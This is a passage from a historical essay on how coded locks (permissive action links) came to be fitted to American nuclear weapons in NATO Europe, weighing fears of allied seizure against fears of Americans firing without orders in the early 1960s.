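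The first locks had another limit. Stevens notes that someone had to operate them on the ground before committing the weapon to its target. On an alert aircraft carrying a bomb with such a lock, the custodians would have unlocked it after receiving the release order and before take-off. The lock would have prevented a pilot who left without an order from arming the bomb, but it would not have stopped one who took off with the bomb unlocked and then disobeyed.

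Sandia's engineers had another reason to keep the lock separate from the devices that prevented accidents. Both are open switches in the arming circuit, but they need to close at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, after the weapon is irrevocably on its way. A lock should close as soon as a genuine order arrives, so that the weapon is ready when the crew needs it. A single switch doing both jobs would have to compromise on one. Sandia therefore used separate hardware for the two functions and assigned them to different parts of its organization. Wilkes's switch had begun on the safety side and ended up on the lock side.

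Officers in Europe asked Cotter and Smith to help work out a system for managing and releasing the locks' codes. When the batteries and chargers began causing problems, two more Sandia engineers, Kenneth Flynn and Gene Ives, took over. They helped the troops with equipment and procedures and told the designers what needed changing.

### The stopgaps

Sandia could not fit its new electromechanical lock to every weapon at once. Wiesner called it development-quality equipment that left "something to be desired", but thought it good enough for a crash program. He also described what the AEC proposed for weapons that could not take the lock.

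| Weapons | The AEC's proposal in May 1962 |
|---|---|
| Bombs for aircraft, and warheads for longer-range missiles | Electromechanical lock that needs a preset number |
| Certain bombs that could not easily take that lock | Mechanical combination lock over the arming-plug socket, with the plug kept in a self-destruct safe |
| Honest John, Nike Hercules and the eight-inch shell | Arming plug kept in a self-destruct safe |
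| Davy Crockett | No specific hardware |

American custodians already held back the arming plug from many Army weapons. On bombs that were hard to fit with a newer device, a mechanical combination lock would cover the plug's socket, so anyone who wanted to use the bomb would need both the plug and the combination. Wiesner meant this older kind of lock to stay only until Sandia had a better device that fitted.

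The short-range weapons would have the safe as protection instead of a lock. Judging by its name, the safe would wreck the plug if someone tried to force it open. A group that overpowered the American guards at a depot might then have warheads but no working plug. But the weapon itself was unchanged, so anyone who got a plug some other way would have had a usable weapon. A custodian also needed time to fetch and insert the plug, but rocket and artillery units that expected several hours' warning could tolerate the delay.

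Davy Crockett was a small nuclear projectile that infantry fired from a recoilless gun. Wiesner called it "a particularly difficult problem" because of its size and because the Army might deploy it well forward. He did not elaborate, but the Jupiter's lock added 12 pounds to a large missile warhead, and a weapon that soldiers carried about a battlefield had little room or weight to spare. A safe would have been a burden too. Forward deployment added to the difficulty because a crew near the front might have only minutes to act and no reliable way to receive a number, and was also the crew most likely to lose its weapon to an advancing enemy.

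### Possession without use

Simmons later described the purpose of the work as "separating the possession of a nuclear weapon from the ability to use it". The Atomic Energy Act instead forbade giving an ally possession, on the assumption that use would follow. A German squadron could have a locked American bomb under its aircraft, inside its own fence and surrounded by its own guards, and still be unable to detonate it. Whether this satisfied the law was a separate matter, and Wiesner said legal and political questions were beyond the scope of his review.

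He was fairly confident that the equipment would give further and "probably decisive" protection against a disturbed individual, who would be unlikely to have the number or the skill to bypass the lock without it. He also thought it would certainly deter the troops holding the weapons from using them without authorization in a crisis or in battle. He probably chose "deter" deliberately over the stronger "prevent".

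Wiesner did not think the equipment could guarantee that a weapon would be useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it. A captured bomb still contained its explosives and nuclear material. The lock was a barrier to people with little time or knowledge of the design, and its makers did not claim that it would withstand a long effort by skilled engineers. To guard against such an effort, Wiesner wanted a weapon that would destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock. He also wanted every future weapon designed with an electronic lock, so that the option would always exist. In his directive, Kennedy told the AEC to study more advanced devices urgently.

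The tamper-resistant version was much harder to develop. Livermore began work on what the laboratories called a permissive arming and protection system, and the AEC moved it to Sandia in mid-1963. Stevens explains that the engineers had no performance specification because nobody had defined the threats or the right response to them. They could calculate the forces that a re-entry switch would meet, but not the skill or patience of someone who had stolen a bomb.

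Much of Sandia's staff was available because atmospheric testing had ended and new weapon projects were scarce. Advanced development grew from perhaps 10 or 15 percent of Sandia's research and development to more than 40 percent in the mid-1960s, and use control was one of its main subjects. The projects were complete by the middle of 1965, but no military customer had asked for the results, so Sandia shelved the technology.

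Later generations of the lock added some of these features. Pilots could enter codes from a controller in the cockpit, and codes grew from four digits to six and then twelve. Some locks allowed only a few wrong attempts, and some could disable the weapon. By the early 2000s, according to Sandia Lab News, the field equipment for managing the codes included a cryptographic processor and fit into a kit the size of a small suitcase.

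## The case that allies might seize or fire American weapons

On 18 September 1962, in a closed session with Lemnitzer, Holifield gave his fullest explanation of why his committee wanted a lock. The transcript, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962), records him saying that American custody at the allied bases had been token, and that some host governments were unstable or had Communists inside them, which added a needless risk of espionage and sabotage. He said Agnew had then suggested an electronic device "with a master control held by our own people" to protect against someone seizing the weapons, or against what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt".

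He was speaking almost two years after the trip, and he wanted Lemnitzer's help. The committee was trying to keep locks off weapons that only Americans held, so it suited him to say that the device had always been meant as a safeguard against allies. But he probably didn't invent that motive, because the committee's staff had written about the same fear before the trip.

On 15 June 1960 Ramey sent Holifield and Anderson a draft amendment to the Atomic Energy Act. It would have allowed a second key for a missile on the European continent only if a multinational NATO crew, rather than a crew from the host country, held that key. Ramey thought this would guard against unauthorized firing, particularly if someone overthrew the host government, and would give "trigger happy" militarists less chance to take over a missile base and start a war. In a footnote to his paper on civilian control, written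 no earlier than that August, he added that a mixed NATO guard would leave the host country's officers with neither a reason nor the means to capture the American key.

The coup argument began as an argument for different guards, before the inspection and before the dispute over which weapons should have locks.

### Turkey, Italy and France

On 27 May 1960 a group of Turkish officers, many of them colonels and majors, overthrew Prime Minister Adnan Menderes. Ramey wrote his memorandum nineteen days later. He didn't mention the coup, but he named Turkey as one of the two countries due to receive Jupiters. The junta expelled fourteen of its own members in November, and the new regime hanged Menderes in September 1961. In February 1962 Colonel Talat Aydemir led a failed revolt in Ankara. However, the officers who took power in 1960 had declared their loyalty to NATO in their first broadcast,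 and there is no sign that they wanted a war with the Soviet Union.

In Italy the worry was partly the Communist Party, which had won more than a fifth of the vote in 1958, and partly that governments did not last long. In July 1960 a cabinet that depended on neo-fascist votes fell after police killed demonstrators. Kohler, the State Department's witness at the public hearing of March 1961, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that this instability was less serious than it looked. The Christian Democrats held 273 seats, short of a majority, so they kept making new alliances with small parties on either side. Cabinets changed, but much the same people returned to office. His account of elections and coalitions was fair, but it did not address coups, which Holifield had also asked about.

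France had the most violent politics of the three. Four retired generals seized Algiers in April 1961 and held it for several days. During the revolt, French scientists set off a nuclear device in the Algerian desert. In August 1962, gunmen who opposed Algerian independence ambushed President Charles de Gaulle's car outside Paris. Holifield raised the attack with Lemnitzer a few weeks later. Holifield had read that seven bullets hit the car and that one passed within inches of de Gaulle's head.

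Holifield believed de Gaulle was almost holding France together by his own prestige. He expected chaos if an assassin killed de Gaulle or if he died of old age. He thought the next government might sympathize with the Algerian terrorists or with the Communists in parliament, and he wanted any nuclear arrangement with France to account for what might happen after de Gaulle's death.

These remarks support the case for the lock less than they first appear to. Holifield mentioned nuclear weapons, but he spent most of the passage on secrets, especially the design of American nuclear submarines, which he doubted French security could protect. A lock on a bomb cannot protect submarine designs, or any other information that a friendly government receives before an unfriendly one replaces it.

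The countries that worried Holifield were also not the ones where an ally could most easily have used a weapon. He told Lemnitzer that Germany was more stable than France, both politically and militarily, yet the best-documented case of a working bomb within an ally's reach is the German alert aircraft. The Jupiters were in countries that did worry him, but they would have been of little use in a coup or other civil conflict. Pender noted in *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* that a special American staff at SACEUR's headquarters worked out the missiles' targets. Probably nobody at the launch site could have aimed one at anything nearby. Rebels could still have fired a missile at its assigned target, or used their hold on the warhead to bargain.

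### An army about to lose

Pender had a different and, I think it is fair to say, more troubling danger in mind. That danger needed no coup.

He thought the Jupiter sites were well protected against almost everything except a deliberate national plan by the host country's forces or a decision by local units during a revolt. The main risk, in his view, was that an allied force would seize or use the weapons in a serious crisis with the Soviet Union, when its government and Washington disagreed about what to do. The regular crews and guards would take the weapons on orders from their own chain of command, so a check on their loyalty would find nothing wrong.

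NATO planned to use tactical nuclear weapons early in a war, and allied units had trained for it. But the new administration wanted a "pause" in which the alliance would fight with conventional weapons before anyone chose nuclear war. A German commander whose front was collapsing might have had bombs on his runway and no permission from SACEUR to use them. Pender thought it prudent to assume that such a commander would use everything he had. Since allied units could physically launch some of the weapons over American objections, he questioned whether the pause was realistic.

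Pender also concluded that the safeguards against use were weakest where the danger was greatest. At a Jupiter base, the Americans strictly controlled a storage area that seldom held a warhead and had nothing to launch one with. The host country controlled the gate at the launch positions, where missiles stood ready with warheads attached. American officers at one base acknowledged the contrast.

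Pender's argument also applies to Germany, where the coup argument is weakest, because it doesn't depend on Communists in the French civil service or on Italian cabinets falling. But he was judging what an ally could do and might want to do. He reported no ally that had tried or threatened to seize or fire the weapons, and he was on the whole impressed by the working relations between the Americans and their hosts.

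### The Genie quarrel

The other half of the committee's case concerned the law, and here the committee mostly accused people in Washington. Holifield's complaint to Lemnitzer that the law was being "avoided and evaded" had taken shape during the winter 1959–60 dispute over arming British fighters with Genie rockets.

The existing idea of custody was hard to apply to Genie. The older bombs had a separate nuclear capsule that Americans could hold back, but Genie did not, so a British fighter carrying one had a complete nuclear weapon on board.

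A legal memorandum of January 1960, kept in the same file as Ramey's paper, sets out how the arrangement would have worked:

1. The rockets would sit on British aircraft in peacetime.
2. The aircraft could take off once British authorities had declared maximum readiness and Norstad, as American commander, or someone above him had confirmed it.
3. A pilot could fire after the target had been identified as hostile under agreed rules, and Norstad or one of his chief subordinates had confirmed that too.
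4. If the pilot landed without firing, "custody" would go back to the United States.

In the last step, custody returned to the United States on landing, so Britain presumably had it in the air. The Defense Department had not yet worked out how the United States would keep custody while the rockets were on the aircraft, and proposed to leave this to the two air forces.

The Defense and State Departments argued first that no transfer would take place, and second that any transfer would happen only in the face of hostilities, when the president could authorize it as commander-in-chief. The committee's lawyers answered that "transfer" ordinarily means moving a thing and handing over possession or control of it, and that both would arguably happen when a crew mounted the rocket or when the aircraft took off. They also cited the 1958 hearings, where officials had repeatedly said that the United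 States would "hold" its weapons. When Representative Marguerite Church had asked on the House floor that June whether any finished weapons would go to allies under the new agreements, Hosmer had replied, "No finished weapons whatsoever."

The lawyers based their view of the president's powers on the steel seizure case of 1952, in which the Supreme Court stopped Truman from taking over the country's steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson had written that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. Congress had considered nuclear help for Britain in 1958 and had chosen to let the British build weapons themselves with American information and materials, which the lawyers called a "do-it-yourself kit". They argued that a president who ignored that choice in peacetime would have weak legal authority.

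The memorandum is more careful than much of what committee members later said. It admits that the case was not clear-cut either way, and it suggests ways to get the same defence legally, including a resolution of Congress, an amendment to the Act, or simply stationing American fighters in Britain.

Britain was also the ally the committee trusted most. Nobody in this dispute seems to have feared that a British squadron would mutiny or that the military would overthrow the British government. Members objected because they had given their colleagues a promise about finished weapons, and officials were about to break it. Ramey called honoring the promise "keeping faith" with Congress, and Holifield used the same phrase to Lemnitzer in 1962.

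The day after the committee's closed hearing of 2 February 1960, a New York newspaper carried an informed account of it, and reporters asked Eisenhower about custody. He told them he did not think the United States should deny its allies weapons that its enemy already had. Marc Trachtenberg draws on this view of Eisenhower's in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), arguing that he deliberately let custody loosen because he wanted the Europeans to have real control of nuclear weapons.

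Other historians also place allied custody near the start of the locks' history. In *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), Peter Stein and Peter Feaver trace the locks to the committee's alarm about the NATO stockpile, and Eric Schlosser gives Agnew's visit a prominent place in *Command and Control* (2013). But if Trachtenberg is right that the White House was content for allies to be able to use the weapons in an emergency, a German squadron that did so might have been acting much as Eisenhower expected. Its action would have been a seizure only under a president who wanted to keep the decision for himself.

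### "Exclusive" custody

In March 1960 the Soviet government complained to Washington about the nuclear help the United States was giving its allies. The United States replied on 26 March that it still had exclusive custody of the warheads. On 16 May the Joint Committee wrote to the Secretary of State about this reply. The committee took the reply to mean that the State Department agreed with many committee members that the law required exclusive American custody until hostilities began. But it found it difficult to understand how custody could be exclusive when the warhead was part of a missile that another country owned and operated.

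Pender admitted in a State Department memorandum of 28 February 1961 that the department had given Moscow an assurance about custody of the weapons before it knew how custody worked. The stockpile agreements its diplomats had negotiated said only that custody was an American responsibility and that the United States would assign people to it. Partly because of this assurance, the department then asked the Pentagon for the detailed arrangements. It received them on 30 January 1961, ten months after giving the assurance.

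Pender wanted Secretary of State Dean Rusk to ask Kennedy for a formal role in supervising the sites, with periodic visits. Without visits, he expected that constant military pressure for greater readiness would wear away whatever rules existed. The department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, forwarded the paper to Rusk, who made no decision, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020).

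Pender finally saw the bases in April 1962 and then conceded most of the committee's legal point. He found it difficult to justify calling American custody of the Jupiters "exclusive" and preferred the Justice Department's early term, "joint custody". He also recalled that officials had asked Congress in 1958 for authority to attach the weapons to aircraft and missiles and keep only the nuclear part under American guard, and that Congress had not granted all of it. The government now seemed to be going further than it had said it would if Congress granted the full request. Pender was an executive branch lawyer writing in a secret report to his own side, so his charge carries more weight than the same one from Holifield.

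### Six choices, and no lock among them

The subcommittee's study of February 1961 gave the new administration six ways of arranging custody:

1. The United States keeps complete possession of the weapons.
2. The United States goes back to keeping the warhead, or its nuclear part, away from the aircraft or missile, as Congress had expected in 1958.
3. The existing "fictional" custody continues, with elements of joint possession between the United States and the host country.
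4. The law openly permits joint possession by the United States and a multinational NATO force.
5. The United States transfers the weapons to an independent NATO force.
6. The United States transfers them to individual countries, on terms that vary from one country to another.

The last five come almost word for word from an outline that the committee's staff drafted on 15 November 1960, in the first month of the tour. The outline credits the idea of joint possession with NATO to a staff suggestion from that summer. The members, or at least their staff, took most of the list with them, so they can't have derived these choices from what they saw at the bases. They added complete American possession at the top.

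Each choice had a serious drawback. The first two would have brought practice back in line with the law's plain meaning, but an aircraft could hardly take off within fifteen minutes if its warhead was in a bunker. The third would have kept the aircraft ready but left Congress misled. The other three would have required Congress to publicly approve something close to what the Soviet Union had accused Washington of doing.

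The study's list does not include a coded lock, though its operational recommendations proposed new ways of arming and disarming weapons to protect against unauthorized use. But the lock turned out to offer a way to avoid the choice, because the weapons and their guards could stay where they were and no government would have to renegotiate anything. Colonels who captured an airfield would have the bombs but no means to set them off, and neither would a loyal commander who wanted to fire before Washington agreed.

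Coded locks were less likely to offend the allies than the alternatives. Bringing in enough American troops to defend every bomb against the host country's army would have shown that the United States distrusted its host. American officers in Europe already worried about giving that impression. Before the survey of April 1962, they told Pender's party to be careful what it discussed at the bases, so that allied personnel would not think they were under special investigation.

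Allied governments also had the opposite worry, that the Americans would refuse to release the weapons when they were needed. Pender suggested inviting NATO's foreign and defence ministers to the air bases to see how ready their own units were, and how little reason they had to worry about being able to order those units into action if they felt they had to. He hoped this would weaken the demand for still looser arrangements. The proposal is strange because the same report called for permissive links, and a lock would have taken away the ability that was meant to reassure the ministers.

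Marvin Stern, the Pentagon official whose committee studied the locks in 1961, believed that they would safeguard American custody and control. In a response quoted by the National Security Archive, Pender said that a lock could not stop anyone from seizing a weapon or getting at it, and so might not settle the dispute with the Joint Committee, though it "would probably remove the primary motive for seizure".

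I think both halves of his reply are right, and they separate the two parts of the committee's case. The lock was a good answer to Pender's own fear of an allied army that wanted to fire the weapons, because such an army would have no use for a bomb that won't explode. It did much less against espionage, which Holifield had named alongside sabotage, because anyone who captured a weapon could still study its design. It did nothing to resolve the legal complaint, because a locked bomb is still an atomic weapon. Holifield seems to have understood this, since in September 1962, three months after Kennedy ordered the locks, he was still asking for a change in the law.

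### What Congress did about Italy

The agreement with Italy gave the committee a chance to act on its fears. The two governments had begun negotiating in June 1959, but a change of cabinet in Rome slowed the talks. They signed on 3 December 1960, during the subcommittee's European tour, and Eisenhower sent the agreement to Congress over Holifield's objection.

At the public hearing on 9 March 1961, Senator George Aiken asked what would happen if Italy changed its government, or even its form of government, after the United States had committed itself. Kohler said that this was unlikely. Senator John Pastore, the committee's vice chairman, pointed out that the agreement permitted cooperation but did not require it, so the president could stop sending information at any time.

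Although the United States could stop future transfers, Holifield pointed out that an unfriendly government would inherit whatever its predecessor had already received. Loper agreed that information was "unrecoverable". Italy would also own any equipment it had bought. It would still have a duty to protect American secrets, but Holifield said a government that had turned against the West would hardly honour that duty.

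Kohler warned that delay could make allies doubt American commitment to the alliance. He reminded the committee that Italy had been raising its defence budget and had been exemplary in trying to meet NATO's requirements, so it would have been unfair to single the country out for suspicion.

Herbert Jehle, a physicist at George Washington University, wrote to the committee that allies might obtain American warheads without taking them by force. Once allied armies had organized themselves around nuclear weapons, he thought, they would be useless without warheads, and the United States would be forced to hand them over. Senator Bennett raised a related worry with Lemnitzer in 1962, saying that local pressure could gradually weaken American custody until little of it remained except on paper.

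Congress nevertheless let the agreement take effect that spring. The committee evidently feared an Italian coup enough to ask difficult questions, but not enough to refuse Italy what Greece, Turkey, West Germany and the Netherlands already had. The delay did get Holifield some of the documents about NATO that the committee had requested long before, and he used the hearing to say publicly that he expected the rest.

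### The Jupiter orders of October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis tested these fears about five weeks after Holifield's meeting with Lemnitzer. Few of the Jupiters could have had locks by then. Turkey was only just taking over its missiles, so Americans still did much of the work at the Turkish sites.

On 22 October, before he told the public about the Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy wanted new instructions sent to the Jupiter crews in Turkey and Italy. The White House tape of the discussion shows he feared that if the United States attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union might retaliate with a limited strike on a missile base in Europe. The crews, not knowing what Washington knew, might mistake the strike for the start of a general war and fire.

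Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, reported that the Joint Chiefs objected to a special message because it would cast doubt on their standing orders, which already required the president's permission. But Nitze also said that a Soviet attack on NATO would call for the European defense plan, which meant nuclear war. Kennedy said this was why he wanted the message sent, and he declined to take the Chiefs' word that the existing orders were enough.

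Kennedy feared that the people at the missiles would launch them by mistake, believing the plan required it. He did not distinguish the Americans from the Turks and Italians. Launching a Jupiter was supposed to take an American officer and one from the host country, so such a mistake would normally have involved both. Nobody in this exchange mentioned a coup, a saboteur or a disloyal ally.

The Joint Chiefs then sent a more pointed cable, telling the American command in Europe to make certain that nobody fired the Jupiters without specific authorization from the president. If anyone tried, the American custodians were to destroy the missiles or make them inoperable. The first instruction restrained Americans as much as allies, but the second makes most sense if the Joint Chiefs expected the custodians to be stopping somebody else, most likely the host country's crew at a Jupiter base.

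The orders therefore support Pender's fear, that allies might use the weapons in a crisis, better than they support Holifield's fear about colonels. They don't show that any ally was preparing to act alone. No ally did, but that is weak evidence that the risk was low, because fighting never began in Europe and no allied commander faced the choice Pender had described.

The cable reversed the custodians' usual instructions. At the bases Pender visited in April, the American air policeman on patrol was to respond by "passive" means if he saw something wrong, and to use his weapon only to protect himself. Destroying the warheads properly would have taken hours and required the host country's help. Pender had noted that a launch could be prevented more quickly by puncturing the missile with rifle fire so that the fuel ran out, or by wrecking the equipment in the launching van with something like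 a grenade. Either method would have left the warhead on the allied base.

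## The case that Americans themselves might act without orders

In October 1958, two years before Holifield's party left for Europe, Fred Iklé finished a study of how an accident or one person's decision might set off a nuclear weapon. He was a sociologist at RAND, a California research organization that worked mostly for the Air Force. No allied squadron was on alert with American bombs yet, so nearly everyone who could have misused one was American.

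In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), Iklé proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and using more of the sensors that keep a warhead from firing until it has gone through a real launch or drop. He worked with Albert Madansky, a statistician, and Gerald Aronson, a psychiatrist.

Madansky argued that thirteen years without an accidental nuclear explosion did not show that American weapons would stay safe as they were handled more often. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each handling of a weapon carries a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. There is a 90 percent chance of getting through 100,000 handlings without one, but over ten million handlings at least one is almost certain. The Air Force was increasing the number of handlings by putting armed bombers on alert and sending weapons to more bases.

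Aronson wrote about mental illness among the people who handled the weapons. A person with delusions may do his job well enough that his colleagues notice nothing, and a weapons technician already has the access and training an outsider would lack.

In January 1958, an Air Force safety group reviewing the warhead planned for the Jupiter missile warned that anyone who knew the circuits, and had a few pieces of equipment and a little time, could detonate it at full yield. The group, whose warning Stevens reproduces, thought this was true of every warhead it had examined. It proposed to rely on guards. Sandia's engineers also wanted a safeguard inside the warhead, so they fitted a switch that stayed open until the missile was in flight. According to Sandia's 1968 history, the switch closed on re-entry, but Stevens, who worked on the warhead, says that the Army objected and the engineers made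 it close during launch instead.

Iklé visited Sandia while he was working on the study. Stevens credits him with an early proposal, perhaps the first, for a lock sealed inside a warhead. The study also helped bring about the Human Reliability Program, under which the armed forces screen people for jobs with nuclear weapons. At Livermore, Foster began research on controlling the use of weapons in about 1958, partly in conjunction with Iklé's work. In June 1960 the Defense Department issued a safety directive requiring "positive measures" to keep anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without proper orders. Stevens thinks the directive was meant to address Iklé's main concern.

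Iklé later made the adoption of his recommendations sound quicker than it was. In a recollection quoted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), a blog post, he said that he had recommended coded locks and two people at every critical control, and that General Curtis LeMay heard of the study and ordered the Air Force to carry out every recommendation. LeMay may well have done so for the two-person controls. In 1959 the Air Force began fitting its bombers with a second arming switch, away from the first, so that two crew members had to agree before an armed bomb could be released. But Sandia did not convert its first Jupiter warheads to coded switches until September 1962, so LeMay's orders can't have put coded locks on weapons in the 1950s.

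### What Stern told Acheson

On 21 February 1961, six days after Holifield wrote to Kennedy, Dean Acheson, who was leading the new administration's review of NATO policy, attended a briefing on the safety of nuclear weapons. Marvin Stern of the Pentagon did most of the talking. Wiesner also attended, as did Henry Owen of the State Department's planning staff and Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist known for his work on the vulnerability of American bombers. John Millar seems to have written the minutes, the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, since his initials follow a remark in them.

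Stern began with the problem that an enemy could destroy the headquarters in Washington, Omaha and Norfolk with a few weapons, which might leave nobody to send the "Go" signal to the American strategic forces. Stern had found that the military did not worry about this, because officers reasoned that aircraft commanders were loyal Americans who would know that a war had started and would attack.

Stern saw two faults in that answer. An uncoordinated attack would miss many of its targets, and an aircraft commander might wrongly believe that war had begun. Lincoln Air Force Base in Nebraska was 40 miles from Omaha, where the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American bomber force, had its headquarters. If a bomb went off by accident at the airfield beside the headquarters, a commander on alert at Lincoln might see the mushroom cloud and take it for a Soviet attack.

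This imagined pilot is the best argument that Americans themselves might act without orders. He is sane and loyal, and he is doing what his superiors have said they expect of him. He would pass screening, and his crew might well agree with him.

Stern also thought the accident was plausible. Four weeks earlier, a B-52 had broken up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and some of the safety devices on one of its bombs had moved to the armed position as it fell. While inspecting weapons in a depot, Stern had found one with a safety device already armed. Crews had also launched a Nike Hercules and a Matador missile by mistake, though neither had a nuclear warhead.

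He also blamed some failures on "idiots and super patriots". At a depot in Seneca, New York, a serviceman had screwed two parts of a warhead together and closed all its circuits. According to Stern, the warhead would have exploded at once if it had contained one more component, whose name censors have removed from the minutes. Millar recorded no example of a super patriot, but the term presumably meant someone who would start a war because he thought his country needed him to.

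Stern then described a measure already taken in the United States. As part of the "Go" signal, headquarters would transmit something to bombers in the air that the crew had to apply to the weapon before the weapon would work. He said that awareness of the command problem in the United States had led to the "interlock-permissive link" and to arrangements for "raising the threshold of command", and that NATO Europe could use the same principles.

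SAC's bombers probably did not have working coded locks by then. Censors have cut the words that would identify the device, Millar added that the arrangement "presumably" applied to newer weapons, and Stevens dates the first conversion kits more than a year later. Stern may have been describing a plan, or a procedure that Millar mistook for hardware. The minutes are better evidence for why Stern thought the link existed than for which weapons had it.

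### Two routes to the same lock

Stern had completed a six-month study of the American forces by the time he briefed Acheson, so he must have begun by about August 1960, before the congressional tour. Together with Iklé's proposal and Foster's research, this makes it very hard to argue that the NATO inspection produced the idea of a lock. The word "permissive" was also in use by February 1961, when the first of that year's Pentagon studies had hardly started. That is hard to reconcile with Stevens's account that the services insisted on the word during those studies.

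The inspection still gave the lock a sponsor in Congress and a specific set of weapons to protect. Holifield later said that Agnew suggested a device after seeing the bases. That may be how the Joint Committee came to the idea, even if the idea began some other way.

Both concerns came up at Acheson's briefing. After Stern spoke about American bombers, Wiesner warned that allied pilots on alert in Europe could take off with American bombs if they wanted to. He told Acheson that the American military had been operating illegally and that Holifield was partly right. Stern already knew a story about a congressman who found the American key to a two-key missile hanging on a control room wall, so he had heard at least some of Congress's complaints. That story also reflects badly on the American custodian, who should have had the key with him.

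Wohlstetter wanted the host countries to have a "Go" code too, so that using a weapon would require two codes. Owen asked about a third signal and learned that weapons could require separate ones from SACEUR, the United States and the host country. For at least part of one afternoon, then, Kennedy's advisers discussed a lock that would have given an allied government a veto over American use of weapons on its soil. Holifield later described a device with its master control in American hands alone, and the United States built that kind.

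Sandia's engineers also kept American and allied dangers on the same list. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a classified report from that October, considers who might deliberately detonate a weapon without permission:

- a crew misled by faulty local intelligence or by a nuclear accident nearby
- an enemy saboteur
- a person acting from psychosis
- whoever took over weapons deployed with non-American forces

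The misled crew resembles Stern's example of the pilot at Lincoln, probably because Del Olson, who drafted much of the report, also gave technical advice to the Pentagon's studies of the lock. Stevens finished the report after Olson left for Washington. He later explained that its new emphasis on deliberate acts came from the weapons deployed forward, whereas the earlier concern had been with acts by America's own forces. This supports an American origin for the research, but also suggests that by late 1961 Europe had become the more urgent reason to continue it.

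### How one unit could widen a war

Pender worried about a German commander with bombs on his runway and no permission to use them. An American commander could have been in the same position, because American units in Europe had their own nuclear weapons.

Suppose Soviet tanks are an hour away from an American battalion with nuclear rockets. The battalion asks for permission to fire and gets no answer. This was quite possible, since Wiesner mentioned a four-hour communications delay at one place in the NATO area. The commander can destroy his weapons, try to move them, or fire them before he loses them. If he fires, he may save his men. But the Soviet general sees a nuclear explosion and cannot know that the president did not order it. He replies with his own nuclear weapons, and by the time Kennedy hears about the first shot, Kennedy can no longer choose whether to start a nuclear war.

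Under Eisenhower, an American commander who used nuclear weapons without orders would have been acting early rather than against policy. Under NATO's strategy, its forces were to count on nuclear weapons from the start of a war, so he might have expected the order within hours. The Kennedy administration wanted the president to have a real choice about whether to give that order.

Kennedy adopted that approach on 22 April 1961, when he approved a policy paper based on Acheson's report. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Goodpaster, February 6*, probably written in 1963, quotes the policy paper's main points. NATO should keep preparing for a nuclear or massive conventional attack, but not "to a degree that would divert needed resources" from preparing non-nuclear forces for lesser threats. The United States would keep its nuclear weapons in Europe, but would add to them only if a program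 was too far advanced to change without political damage, or to meet a clear need that weapons outside the theater could not.

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained the reasoning to the allies in Athens in May 1962, a month before Kennedy ordered the locks. He said NATO could no longer expect to use nuclear weapons first and avoid retaliation, and that even a local exchange could lead to general nuclear war. He allowed for a very limited use, meant mainly to show the alliance's will, as a "next-to-last option". Such a demonstration would need tight control. The Soviet government might understand one explosion as a warning, but would be unlikely to if battalions along the front were firing without orders.

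Wiesner had gone further at the February briefing, saying that using tactical nuclear weapons in Europe was not feasible because it was bound to escalate. He compared keeping them there to putting a stick of dynamite in the house to stay aware of the danger of fire.

None of the passages Smith quotes is about locks, so the connection between the strategy and the locks is partly an inference, but a small one. A president who wants the alliance to fight without nuclear weapons for a while has to be able to stop his own officers from using them. Smith thought that under this policy, every production schedule and dispersal plan since April 1961 had aimed to make tactical nuclear weapons less available and restrict their use, despite what McNamara had told the allies in Paris about increasing their number.

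### Orders about the weapons and orders about their use

Kennedy's first written orders on the subject treated the security of the weapons separately from the authority to use them. In April 1961, National Security Action Memorandum (NSAM) 36 called for better security against unauthorized use of the nuclear weapons in NATO Europe, while NSAM 37 dealt with the procedures under which SACEUR could use them. Even if guards kept allies from seizing a bomb, an American general could still have used one because the procedures let him interpret his instructions too loosely.

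The committee under General Partridge examined command and control that summer and found the existing controls adequate. According to the National Security Archive, it reported that commanders of nuclear units had orders neither to fire nor to make final preparations for firing without specific authority from Norstad, as the American commander-in-chief in Europe. The committee also recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allies, and it thought permissive links would make the controls on unauthorized use more effective.

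An order not to fire works only if the officer who receives it obeys, and he may be tempted to disobey just when he is about to lose his weapons. If the weapons were locked and the code was kept elsewhere, he could not fire them even if he decided to.

Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy that the committee had not concentrated on weapons security and that the Defense Department should look into it further. NSAM 122 took up the issue again in January 1962. The White House was still pressing the question of seizure by allies after the Pentagon had reported on its own commanders' instructions. This weakens any claim that fear of Americans acting without orders had replaced fear of allies seizing the weapons.

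### The commander who already had permission

Some American commanders could have fired nuclear weapons without a new order and without violating their existing orders. Eisenhower had given written predelegation, a president's advance permission to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. His guidelines, "Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons", date from 16 May 1957. William Burr of the National Security Archive published the complete text, having earlier been able to release only a heavily censored version.

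Instructions followed in 1959. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that they were meant mainly for a nuclear attack on the United States after which the president and the responsible Defense Department officials could not reach each other immediately. The released papers left unclear how many commanders had the delegated authority. Kennedy and Johnson apparently left the instructions in force.

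Predelegation was an answer to the problem Stern put to Acheson. If a few Soviet weapons could kill everyone entitled to give the order, then someone outside Washington had to be able to give it, or the Soviet Union might hope to strike without any reply. But permission that becomes valid when communications fail depends heavily on a commander's judgment, because a broken cable or a storm, and not only an attack, can cut him off from the president. On 30 January 1961, ten days after the inauguration, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian attack and could not reach the president could start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

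Stern preferred to keep the decision at a high level and make the people responsible for it harder to kill. A two- or three-star general was always in the air over Omaha, and the cruiser *Northampton* was an alternative command post at sea. With a link on the weapon, a bomber crew would have to wait for a signal from one of these posts instead of judging for itself whether a war had started. The links could have left the United States unable to retaliate if no commander survived to send the signal. But without them, even a surviving general could not prevent a pilot from acting before he heard from anyone.

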